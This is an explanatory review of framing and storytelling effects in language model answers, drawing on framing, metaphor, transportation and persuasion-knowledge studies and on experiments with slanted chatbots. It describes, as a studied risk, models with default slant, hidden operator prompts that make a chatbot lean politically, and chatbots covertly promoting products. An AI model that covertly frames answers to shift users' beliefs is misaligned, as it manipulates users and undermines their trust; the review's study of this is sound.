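# Framing and Storytelling in Language Model Answers: How They Change Beliefs and Whether People Notice

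## What frames and persuasive stories are, and what it means to notice them

Framing is the influence a text has through how it presents facts, including which facts it selects or omits, how it words them and which it puts first. Communication scholars and psychologists have studied framing for decades, mostly in news reports, survey questions and advertising. It also occurs in the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models for facts and receive prose, which always has an order and an emphasis. Even an accurate answer can therefore influence readers through its framing.

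### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened after an imaginary town cut its speed limit to 20 miles an hour. One answer might run:

> In the first year, road injuries fell by a fifth, from 50 to 40, and serious injuries halved, from 8 to 4. The average car journey takes about a minute longer. The scheme cost $400,000.

Another might run:

> The town spent $400,000 on the scheme, and drivers now lose about a minute on the average journey. Injuries went from 50 to 40 in the first year. In a similar town nearby that kept its old limit, they went from 50 to 45.

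Every sentence in both answers is true, and both draw on the same records. The first answer opens with injuries and the second with money. The wording also differs. A journey that "takes about a minute longer" becomes a minute that drivers "lose", and "fell by a fifth" becomes "went from 50 to 40". The omissions probably matter most. The first answer leaves out the nearby town, whose figures suggest that about half of the improvement might have happened anyway, and the second leaves out the halving of serious injuries. Someone who read only one answer would have a hard time guessing what the other contained.

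A frame is the selection, emphasis and wording that make one reading of a matter more likely than another. This definition follows *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which reduced the idea to selection and salience. A writer selects parts of a situation and makes them salient, meaning easier to notice, more meaningful or easier to remember. This favours a particular view of the problem, its cause, who deserves blame or what to do about it. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the moral failing and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not cover all four. The two answers about the speed limit differ only in the problem they describe: injuries in one, time and money in the other.

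Entman also argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers unable to weigh a situation fairly, because a few scattered facts from the other side do not undo a dominant frame. The second answer above, for example, mentions the fall in injuries but still favours one side. A frame in a text may not affect its readers, though, especially if they already have firm views on road safety. A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice that the frame causes. To find one, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different versions and compare what they think afterwards.

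Researchers distinguish two types of framing. Equivalence framing describes logically identical options in different words. For example, a surgeon can tell patients that 90% survive an operation or that 10% die. A patient who would accept the operation under one description but refuse it under the other is responding only to the wording, which looks like a plain mistake. Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others. In survey work by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, cited by Entman, most people supported the rights of AIDS patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. It is much harder to call this a mistake, because each question brought to mind different but real reasons.

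A chatbot's answer to an open question is mostly emphasis framing, which makes slant hard to measure because there may be no neutral version to compare the answer with. Entman imagines an issue that wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval depending on which of three frames a pollster uses. To say which figure is the public's real opinion, people would have to agree on which frame was the fairest and most complete, and they generally don't. Experimenters get around this by comparing two slanted versions with each other, or a slanted version with one they have judged balanced. These comparisons measure how far apart the groups of readers are, but not how far either group is from the truth.

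A story can influence readers as a frame does, without using statistics. The chatbot could have described a nine-year-old who was hit by a car outside her school a month before the new limit took effect, and then her walk to school a year later. Narrative persuasion is a change in belief or attitude caused by a story that makes no explicit argument. The girl's story doesn't show that lower limits prevent injuries in general. The reader draws that conclusion, perhaps more readily when absorbed in the story. Researchers call this absorption "transportation" and measure it with questionnaires.

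### Where framing ends and something else begins

False statements are the easiest to distinguish from frames. If the chatbot had written that injuries fell by half, anyone with the records could have caught the error, whereas both answers above would pass a fact-check. Omissions are harder to distinguish. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception*, which explains how the agency judges sales and advertising practices, covers omissions as well as claims. The agency takes the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and the omission must be "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. A company selling speed-limit schemes could plausibly fail that test by not mentioning the nearby town, even if every sentence in its brochure were true.

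Overt persuasion states a conclusion and the reasons for it ("the town should keep the limit, because..."), so a reader can see what is at stake and object. Covert persuasion makes the case within a conversation about something else, as when a user asks for help planning a bicycle route and gets the route plus a few warm remarks about the new limit. Both kinds use frames, since even the most candid advocate has to choose where to start.

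Manipulation has no agreed definition, but a workable one is influence that succeeds only because its target does not see how it works or what it is for. By that definition, framing is not always manipulative. A doctor who gives the survival rate first to calm a frightened patient could explain that choice, and the patient might well be grateful. The same frame would be manipulative if it stopped working once the patient understood why the doctor chose it. Whether people notice a frame, and whether noticing makes any difference to them, therefore matters to the ethics of framing as well as to the size of its effects.

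### How a language model arrives at a frame

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same kind of step produces a number such as "40" and a verb such as "fell" or "went", so an answer's frame and content form together, with no separate stage that gathers the facts before they are put into words.

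The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. Developers first set these numbers by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and correcting it each time. They then adjust the numbers with example answers and with ratings from people or other models, so that the system follows instructions and replies in a way users like. Either stage can slant the answers. A slant that nobody asked for in the prompt is a default slant, which some papers call latent bias.

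Slant can also come from instructions, which is called instructed slant or, in some papers, prompting bias. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service, such as a shop or a news site, gives the model and that users usually do not see. An operator who wrote "emphasise the costs of traffic schemes" would tend to get something like the second answer above. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a similar method. They made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, lean liberal or conservative without retraining it, by attaching hidden instructions to every message that participants sent. Experiments like this measure what an operator could do to users on purpose, so a study of default slant is needed to learn what users get when nobody is trying to slant the answers.

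### Three kinds of noticing

A person who "notices" a slanted answer may have noticed that the text leans, that someone means it to persuade, or that their own view has changed. Any of these can happen without the others. A newspaper reader may see that a column is slanted but take the slant for the columnist's honest opinion. A shopper may know that an advertisement is meant to sell shoes and see no slant in it. Either of them may change their mind and believe they had held the new view all along.

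That last possibility has some experimental support. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams asked people whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, the participants read a one-sided text, stated their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. Participants were more likely to change their belief if the text contradicted it, and they tended to remember their original answer as closer to their current belief than it was. Someone who went from 3 to 6 on a scale might remember having started at 5, and so notice only one point of a three-point shift. The method needs a record of the earlier answer because asking people afterwards whether a text changed their mind relies on their memory of what they believed before, which may be wrong.

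The main theory of what happens when people recognise persuasion comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics over their lives and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. Learning that something is a tactic causes what the theory calls a change of meaning. For example, once a customer learns that a salesperson's friendly question is a sales technique, they respond to it differently.

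Merely asking people whether they intend to do something tends to change how much they do it. In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) tested whether this effect depends on the question seeming innocent. They asked students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later asked how often they had. They varied only the sponsor named in a small tag under the question.

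| Question about flossing | Times flossed in the week |
|---|---|
| None asked | 6.41 |
| Question with no sponsor | 10.00 |
| Sponsor: American Dental Association | 8.30 |
| Sponsor: "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers" (fictitious) | 1.75 |

In a separate test, people rated on a seven-point scale how plainly such questions were attempts to persuade. The unsponsored version scored 2.43 and the version from a self-interested sponsor scored 5.89. So the same words pushed behaviour in opposite directions once readers saw a motive behind them. The size of the backlash should be treated with some caution, because the participants were students reporting on their own flossing, and a parallel question about fatty food showed no backlash, with a self-interested sponsor only cancelling most of the effect. Williams and colleagues also found that people corrected for the influence only when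 they had enough attention to spare, which someone skimming a chatbot's answer at work may not have.

The theory predicts that people respond differently when they recognise persuasion, though they need not resist it. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues covered 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content. The labels raised recognition and resistance, and lowered opinions of the brand. A broader meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), likewise found that recognising persuasion mostly makes people judge marketers less favourably, though results varied considerably between studies. But *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) found in four studies that when a seller used a tactic people consider credible, thinking about persuasion made them trust the seller more.

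It is unclear how well any of this applies to language models. The theory is about recognising somebody's intent, and a default slant may have no intent behind it. A user who thinks "this chatbot leans a bit left" has noticed a slant without recognising any intent, and it isn't obvious that this would trigger the defences people use against salespeople.

### Counting who notices

After participants had finished talking to the chatbot, Fisher and colleagues asked them whether the models had seemed "biased in any way". Of those who had used a slanted model, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", rather than "likely no" or "definitely no". Some of them may not have noticed the slant, because the question itself introduces the idea of bias, and "in any way" covers suspicions unrelated to the slant in the experiment. We can't tell from the 54% how many people can spot a biased chatbot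 without knowing how many would say the same of a balanced model.

In an invented example, 100 people read a slanted text, another 100 read a balanced one, and everyone is asked whether what they read was biased. A yes to the slanted text is a hit, and a yes to the balanced text is a false alarm. The hit rate is 54% in both rows below.

| Readers | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of everything | 54 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.10 |
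| Able to tell the difference | 54 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.38 |

The last column, pronounced "d prime", combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number. It converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve (54% becomes 0.10, 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28) and subtracts the false-alarm value from the hit value. Zero means that readers cannot tell slanted text from balanced text. The readers in the top row say "biased" about half the time whether the text is slanted or balanced, so a headline reporting that 54% of them detected the slant would be badly misleading.

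Few people score very high on tasks like this. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) compared the words that readers marked as biased in political statements with those that experts marked. Readers without any aid averaged a d′ of 0.96, roughly what 54 hits and 20 false alarms would give in the table. They were better at leaving neutral words unmarked than at finding biased ones, and even the high scorers found only 50–60% of the biased words.

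When a study has no balanced condition, a milder treatment can serve as a partial baseline. In the shopping experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.3% of participants reported bias or promotional steering when a chatbot actively pushed certain products, compared with about 11% under product placement alone. The 11% is not strictly a false-alarm rate, because product placement is also a form of promotion. The experimenters also asked participants who had noticed something which products were involved. Under active persuasion, their answers were 80.1% accurate, which is better evidence that they really noticed the promotion than a yes to a general question.

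### The size of an effect

Experiments on framing use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD) to compare them. The SD measures how far answers in a group typically fall from the group's average. Suppose people rate their support for the 20-mile limit from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20, and the average is 54 after one frame and 50 after the other. The effect is (54 − 50) ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. A shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average person in the higher group above about 58% of the other group, a difference nobody would notice in a conversation with one person.

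More than a billion people now use language models, so a slant that persuaded one user in a hundred would change ten million minds, mostly in the same direction. Newspapers with opposite leanings partly offset one another, but a slant in one widely used model reaches all its users at once.

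## The disease problem and the crime metaphor

Psychologists were testing frames on questionnaires decades before people could ask chatbots questions. Two of their experiments are especially well known. In one, people choose between medical programmes for fighting a disease, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. In the other, people read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. The disease result has been replicated many times, though with a smaller effect. The crime result is less certain, and the dispute over it shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a single word.

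### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One question asked them to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes, assuming that the scientific estimates of the results were exact. Everyone read the same introduction, followed by one of two versions of the programme descriptions.

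| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Yet the share choosing the sure option dropped by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each group read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves or had much chance to notice that the wording mattered.

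### Why the preference reverses

On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the sure option. Someone who gave every life the same weight would have no reason to prefer one programme over the other in either version.

According to prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had developed a few years earlier, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The wording sets that point. "Saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. In the theory, each further unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.

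A common way to write this down is a value function, v, which turns a number of lives or dollars into a felt value:

- for a gain of x, v = x^0.88
- for a loss of x, v = −λ × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's later work on money gambles. Any exponent below 1 bends the curve in the right way. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is a number above 1, because losses generally hurt more than equal gains please. It multiplies both options in the loss version and so can't change which one wins, which means we can set it to 1 here. Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

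| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Sure option |
| Lives lost | −(400^0.88) = −194.9 | 2/3 × −(600^0.88) = −185.6 | Gamble |

The preference reverses. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is less appealing than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is easier to accept than 400 certain deaths.

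The curve alone doesn't fit the data perfectly. It favours the sure option by 14% in the top row and the gamble by only 5% in the bottom row, whereas the actual majorities were about equally large. The fit is better if we add the theory's second component, which is that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. If a two-thirds chance counted as 0.6, for instance, the gamble's value in the bottom row would rise from −185.6 to −167.1. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory an approximate and incomplete description, and some people's choices don't follow it.

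None of this would matter much if people rephrased problems for themselves before answering. Another of the classroom questions suggests that they rarely do. It asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Seventy-three percent of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while only 3% chose the opposite combination. Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. The addition is easy, but people have to think of doing it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the totals, all 86 picked the better pair.

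Someone who reads a single chatbot answer is in a similar position, because they see one description and nothing prompts them to construct another. This is likely to matter for health questions. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about an imaginary vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains.

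### Repeating the experiment

The original 50-point gap was probably an overestimate. In 1998 Anton Kühberger published a meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices framed as gains or losses, with nearly 30,000 participants in total. The average effect was small to moderate, and it varied a lot with study design. The Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments, including the disease problem, in 36 samples of participants. In more than 6,000 people, the disease problem produced an effect of about 0.6 SD, compared with about 1.1 SD in the original study. An effect of 0.6 SD corresponds roughly to 63% choosing the sure option in one version and 37% in the other.

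That is still a large effect for a change of wording, and it makes the disease problem one of the more dependable findings in psychology. Other equivalence frames may not work as well. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cites earlier findings that the effect changes when outcomes have low probabilities, or when the problem gives the percentage of lives saved instead of the number.

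### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the two versions of the disease problem are the same question, so he questions the usual view that people who answer them differently are irrational. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. Someone who says "I have $20" to a friend short of cash is not lying if they have $25. So "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. The sure option would then be better than the gamble in the "saved" version and worse in the "die" version, so it would be sensible to choose differently.

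Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers. He found the usual framing effect among those who took them as minimums but none among those who took them as exact. A minority who read them as maximums showed the reverse effect. He also reported that the effect largely went away when he added "exactly" to the numbers, as in "exactly 200 people will be saved."

The evidence from how people read the numbers is suggestive, but Mandel couldn't assign readings at random. People who read the numbers differently may differ in other ways, and some may have settled on the reading that fitted their choice. The "exactly" test is cleaner because it changes the text. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated it for Data Colada, a blog about research methods, and still found the framing effect with the extra word. The original question already told people to treat the estimates as exact, which may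 also count against Mandel's explanation, though a participant hurrying through a classroom questionnaire could easily miss that instruction.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival explanation, people reduce the options to a gist and hardly use the numbers. In the saving version, the gist is "some people live" against "some live or nobody does", which favours the certain option. In the dying version, it is "some people die" against "some die or nobody does", which favours the gamble. The theory could be true alongside a weak version of Mandel's view, in which the "at least" reading strengthens the effect but doesn't fully explain it. This combination seems most likely to us on current evidence, but the question is far from settled.

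Slanted answers are still a concern if Mandel is right, because readers of the two versions come away believing different things about how many people will live, and the writer can still defend each sentence as accurate. The dispute does affect whether we should blame the reader. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes an error, which breaks a rule of logic in a laboratory, from a mistake, which has bad consequences in ordinary life. A friend who says "200 will be saved" usually has a reason for putting it that way, so taking the wording as a hint is often a good habit, but it is a worse one when the wording comes from a language model that has no inside knowledge to hint at.

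### Crime as a beast or a virus

Arithmetic can convert one version of the disease problem into the other, but it can't convert a chatbot's statement that crime is "plaguing" a city into a statement that crime is "preying on" it. The crime metaphor is closer to emphasis framing because it makes some features of crime stand out.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. For a virus, people suggested finding the source, vaccinating and teaching better hygiene, and for a beast, hunting it down and then killing or caging it. The researchers wanted to know whether these ideas would carry over to crime.

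In the main experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the paragraph was the same in both versions. It said that crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, longer sentences) and social reform (schools, jobs, health care).

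Later experiments cut the metaphor to one word and varied its position. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about crime, but never saw the metaphor itself. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then tested whether the effect would hold when people could compare ready-made policies. The last two columns show the share of people who favoured enforcement.

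| How readers met the word | What they did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphors through the text | Suggested a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word, in the first sentence | Suggested a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Synonym task before reading | Suggested a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word, in the first sentence | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word, in the last sentence | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |
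| One word, in the first sentence (2013) | Ranked listed policies | 42% | 31% |

The two rows without an effect help explain how the metaphor works. If "beast" had merely brought cages to mind, the synonym task should have had an effect too, and putting "beast" in the last sentence should have had the largest effect, because people would have read it most recently. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people read what follows. For example, the text said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which sounds different after a beast than after a virus. If they are right, the opening sentence of an answer deserves more suspicion than the closing one. However, the evidence is one pair of experiments with fewer than 200 people in each.

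### Did readers notice the metaphor?

After giving their solutions, the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Just 3% underlined the metaphor, and most chose the statistics, which were identical in both versions. In the other 2011 experiments that used a metaphor, the figure ranged from 7% to 15%.

The metaphor shifted the share of students favouring enforcement by 18 points, so as few as 18% of them may have had an answer that depended on which version they read. The rest would have given the same answer either way, and were right not to credit the metaphor. We therefore can't conclude that all 97% who didn't name the metaphor were fooled. The 3% who named it should be compared with the 18% or more whom it moved, which still leaves most of the affected students unaware. The question also asked only for the single most influential part, and some students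 may have wanted to appear to base their opinions on murder rates.

That last worry led to a different test in the 2013 experiments, which asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Fewer than half could produce the metaphor or something close to it. Those who had forgotten it gave answers that matched it 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who remembered, so remembering the word didn't protect people from its influence. But a person can remember "beast" without noticing that it favors policing, and the experiments didn't ask people whether the text favored one response to crime or whether their own view had changed.

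### The failed replications and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test four times and found no effect of the metaphor. They improved the design by adding a third group, which read that crime was "a problem", and by removing phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems", from half the texts. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before showing them any text. The first three experiments, one in Dutch and two in English, had about 250 people each, which is too few to find a small effect reliably. In the fourth, which had 1,026 people, enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read about a beast, 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

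The report itself did seem to influence people. In the American experiment that measured views before and after reading, the average number of enforcement policies among people's top two choices rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word they had read. Part of the rise may be reasonable, because the earlier question was about large American cities in general and the later one was about a city where crime was soaring. Still, telling people about a crime wave may affect their views more than the word used to describe it.

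The argument in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's (2015) reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, depended on reclassifying one of the five policies, neighbourhood watches and community outreach. In 2011, raters had placed this policy at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), so both teams counted it as enforcement. New raters in 2014 placed it at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the effect again in the combined data from their own new experiment and the largest of the failed replications, with 34.0% of beast readers choosing enforcement, compared with 29.6% of virus readers.

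This is a fair point, but the result is fragile, because moving one of the five options to the other category reverses it. Under the old classification, the same combined data showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with virus readers more in favour of enforcement. It also isn't clear that opinion about neighbourhood watches had changed, because the earlier rating came from only 35 people and was barely above the midpoint.

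A new experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it removed the disputed option. In it, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 25.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to the comparison with "a problem". When they asked people to rate how severe each description made crime sound on a 101-point scale, "beast" and "virus" scored about 80 and "problem" scored 58. Replacing either metaphor with "problem" therefore also makes crime sound less severe.

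We think a one-word metaphor probably affects some people, but much less than it first appeared to. The gap between the beast and virus versions was 17 or 18 points when people wrote their own solutions, 11 when they ranked policies and under 8 in the two-option test. The 2011 paper drew attention by reporting that the metaphor divided people more than party did. In the two-option test, however, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's.

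### What limits frames in politics

Most political frames are more obvious than a change of one noun. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects (by convention, around half a standard deviation) on the attitudes and emotions people reported, but negligible effects on behaviour.

Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. Chong and Druckman studied this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using opinions on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that competition changes the influence of frames without removing it, and that a frame's quality matters more than how often people hear it. In an election campaign, opponents answer each other, but a chatbot user may hear only one frame. The larger effects from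 one-sided experiments could therefore be a better guide to chatbot conversations, at least until the user reads something else.

A frame's effect also depends on its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same frames either to a source that readers found credible, such as the New York Times, or to one they didn't, such as the National Enquirer. The frames worked only when the source was credible. A model's frame should therefore move people more if they trust the model.

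The effects of framing also fade over time. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) found that when opposing messages arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. But people who had thought carefully about the issue when they first met it held on to their early opinions and gave the later message less weight. Careful reading can therefore make a frame last longer, so it may not be a reliable defense against framing.

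Firm prior opinions probably limit framing effects the most. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames on either side by falling back on their party loyalties. The crime studies may show a similar pattern, since the metaphors influenced Democrats and independents but had no consistent effect on Republicans, who already tended to favour enforcement.

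In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) separate people's initial opinions from how they revise them. They asked 391 British adults about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated either a positive statement ("Penalty shootouts are a good way...") or its negative counterpart, chosen at random. They then read three Reddit comments and rated the same statement again. The study mainly tested whether language models could imitate these changes of mind, and a few models reacted to the wording where people did not.

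On shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people who saw the positive statement initially reported more support, while on basic income there was no clear difference. But the wording had no detectable effect on how much the comments changed people's support. On basic income, for example, average support fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale in one group and 0.36 in the other.

If two groups start apart and then move by the same amount, they finish apart, so the effect of the wording hasn't worn off. But the starting difference may not have been a real difference of opinion. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and someone who denies that shootouts are a bad way to settle a match doesn't necessarily think they are a good one. Still, the study suggests that a slanted question won't necessarily make people weigh later arguments differently. A slanted answer differs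 from a slanted question because it supplies arguments as well as wording.

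## Stories and moral appeals compared with plain facts

Chatbot users mostly read whole answers, so a loaded word such as "beast" is only a small part of what might sway them. An answer can also persuade through facts, an appeal to values or a story. Psychologists have long had evidence that stories change beliefs, and a model can now write one about the user's own life in seconds. But when researchers told chatbots to argue in different ways, the ones that gave many facts changed opinions most. Those chatbots chose facts that supported one side, which is itself a form of framing, so the result doesn't show that framing is weak.

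### A murder at the mall

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports the best-known experiments on absorption in stories. Students at Ohio State University read a nine-page account titled "Murder at the Mall", in which a college student takes her little sister, Katie, to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the girl to death. The account came from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*, where Nuland described the killing to explain how bodies die. It contains no argument about crime or mental illness, but a reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision.

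Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements are about attention (agreeing with "I found my mind wandering" lowers the score), and others are about emotion or mental images, such as a vivid picture of Katie. As a check, Green and Brock wrote a second version of the story in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle and nobody dies. Readers' scores averaged 62 for this version and 74 for the murder story.

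The students also answered questions about their beliefs. Green and Brock split them into a more absorbed half and a less absorbed half and compared their answers. The table shows results from the largest experiment with this story, which had 274 students. Higher numbers mean beliefs closer to what the story implies.

| Belief | More absorbed | Less absorbed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal stabbings are common | 11.56 | 10.78 | 0.31 SD |
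| Psychiatric patients need tighter control | 97.50 | 94.25 | 0.16 SD |
| The world is unjust | 66.32 | 59.57 | 0.29 SD |
| Crime doesn't pay | 43.99 | 38.44 | 0.36 SD |

The difference on psychiatric patients could easily be chance in this experiment alone, though it held up when Green and Brock combined three experiments.

A bigger worry is that Green and Brock didn't control how absorbed these students became, so people who already thought the world was violent may have found the story more gripping. To test this, they asked another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story. The earlier beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed, and the absorbed readers changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about injustice. The best evidence that absorption helps change beliefs comes from a final experiment with a different story and 258 people,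 in which reading instructions that reduced absorption also weakened the story's effect on beliefs. However, the first two experiments had no group that read nothing, so they show what absorption adds but don't measure how much the story persuaded people overall.

Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. Both groups were about equally absorbed in the story, and their beliefs were mostly similar too. In the first experiment, about a third of the students couldn't correctly say afterwards which label they had seen, even though it was in bold at the top of the first page.

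### The parts that rang false

In the second experiment, 69 students read the story, answered the other questions, and then went back through the text to circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Green and Brock called this "Pinocchio circling". The more absorbed readers drew 4.1 circles on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed readers.

Green and Brock took this as a sign that absorbed readers doubt less. They may be right, but doubt could also reduce absorption, since a reader who keeps noticing implausible details will find it hard to stay absorbed. The number of circles is also a poor measure of skill, because the story came from a real case and a reader who circled nothing may have been correct.

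The task doesn't measure whether readers noticed a slant, an intent to persuade or a change in their own views. A reader could believe every line and still see that the story made psychiatric patients look dangerous, or circle twenty lines without realising that their opinion of shopping malls had changed. The results do suggest that the readers whose beliefs end up closest to a story are also the least likely to object to its details, which is a reason not to rely on spontaneous doubt as a safeguard.

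### How much stories persuade, and why

In 2016 Braddock and Dillard pooled experiments on exposure to stories and found average correlations of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes. These equal roughly 0.35 and 0.4 SD, somewhat less than the 0.6 SD for the disease problem. We can't tell from these averages whether a story works better than an argument. A 2015 meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics in health communication and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

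Green and Brock offered three explanations for the effect of stories. The first is that absorbed readers argue back less. When Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts, the students gave reactions such as "Horrifying", which could not be sorted into thoughts for or against a view on psychiatric patients. The second is that a vivid story resembles first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. The third is that readers become attached to the characters and give their experiences more weight. Researchers often study a related process called identification, in which the reader sees events from a character's position. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing later research, still list reduced resistance to persuasion as a likely result of transportation. It is hard to say which explanation matters most, because a reader who is absorbed in a story usually also likes its characters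 and has little wish to argue with it.

A story may keep persuading people after they learn it is untrue. Green and Donahue reported this in 2011, according to the psychologist Andy Luttrell's notes to an interview with Green on the podcast *Opinion Science*.

Stories look less persuasive outside the laboratory. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier analyses of the forum, neither of which found a strong link between telling a story and winning a delta. But people can only award a delta if they notice that their mind has changed. If stories tend to change minds without readers realising it, this measure would miss much of their effect.

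### Stories written by models

In *Can AI Tell Good Stories?* (2024), Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people human-written and ChatGPT-written versions of the same stories. The ChatGPT versions were about as persuasive, although readers found them less absorbing. If stories persuaded mainly by absorbing readers, the ChatGPT versions should have persuaded less, so something else in the stories probably contributed.

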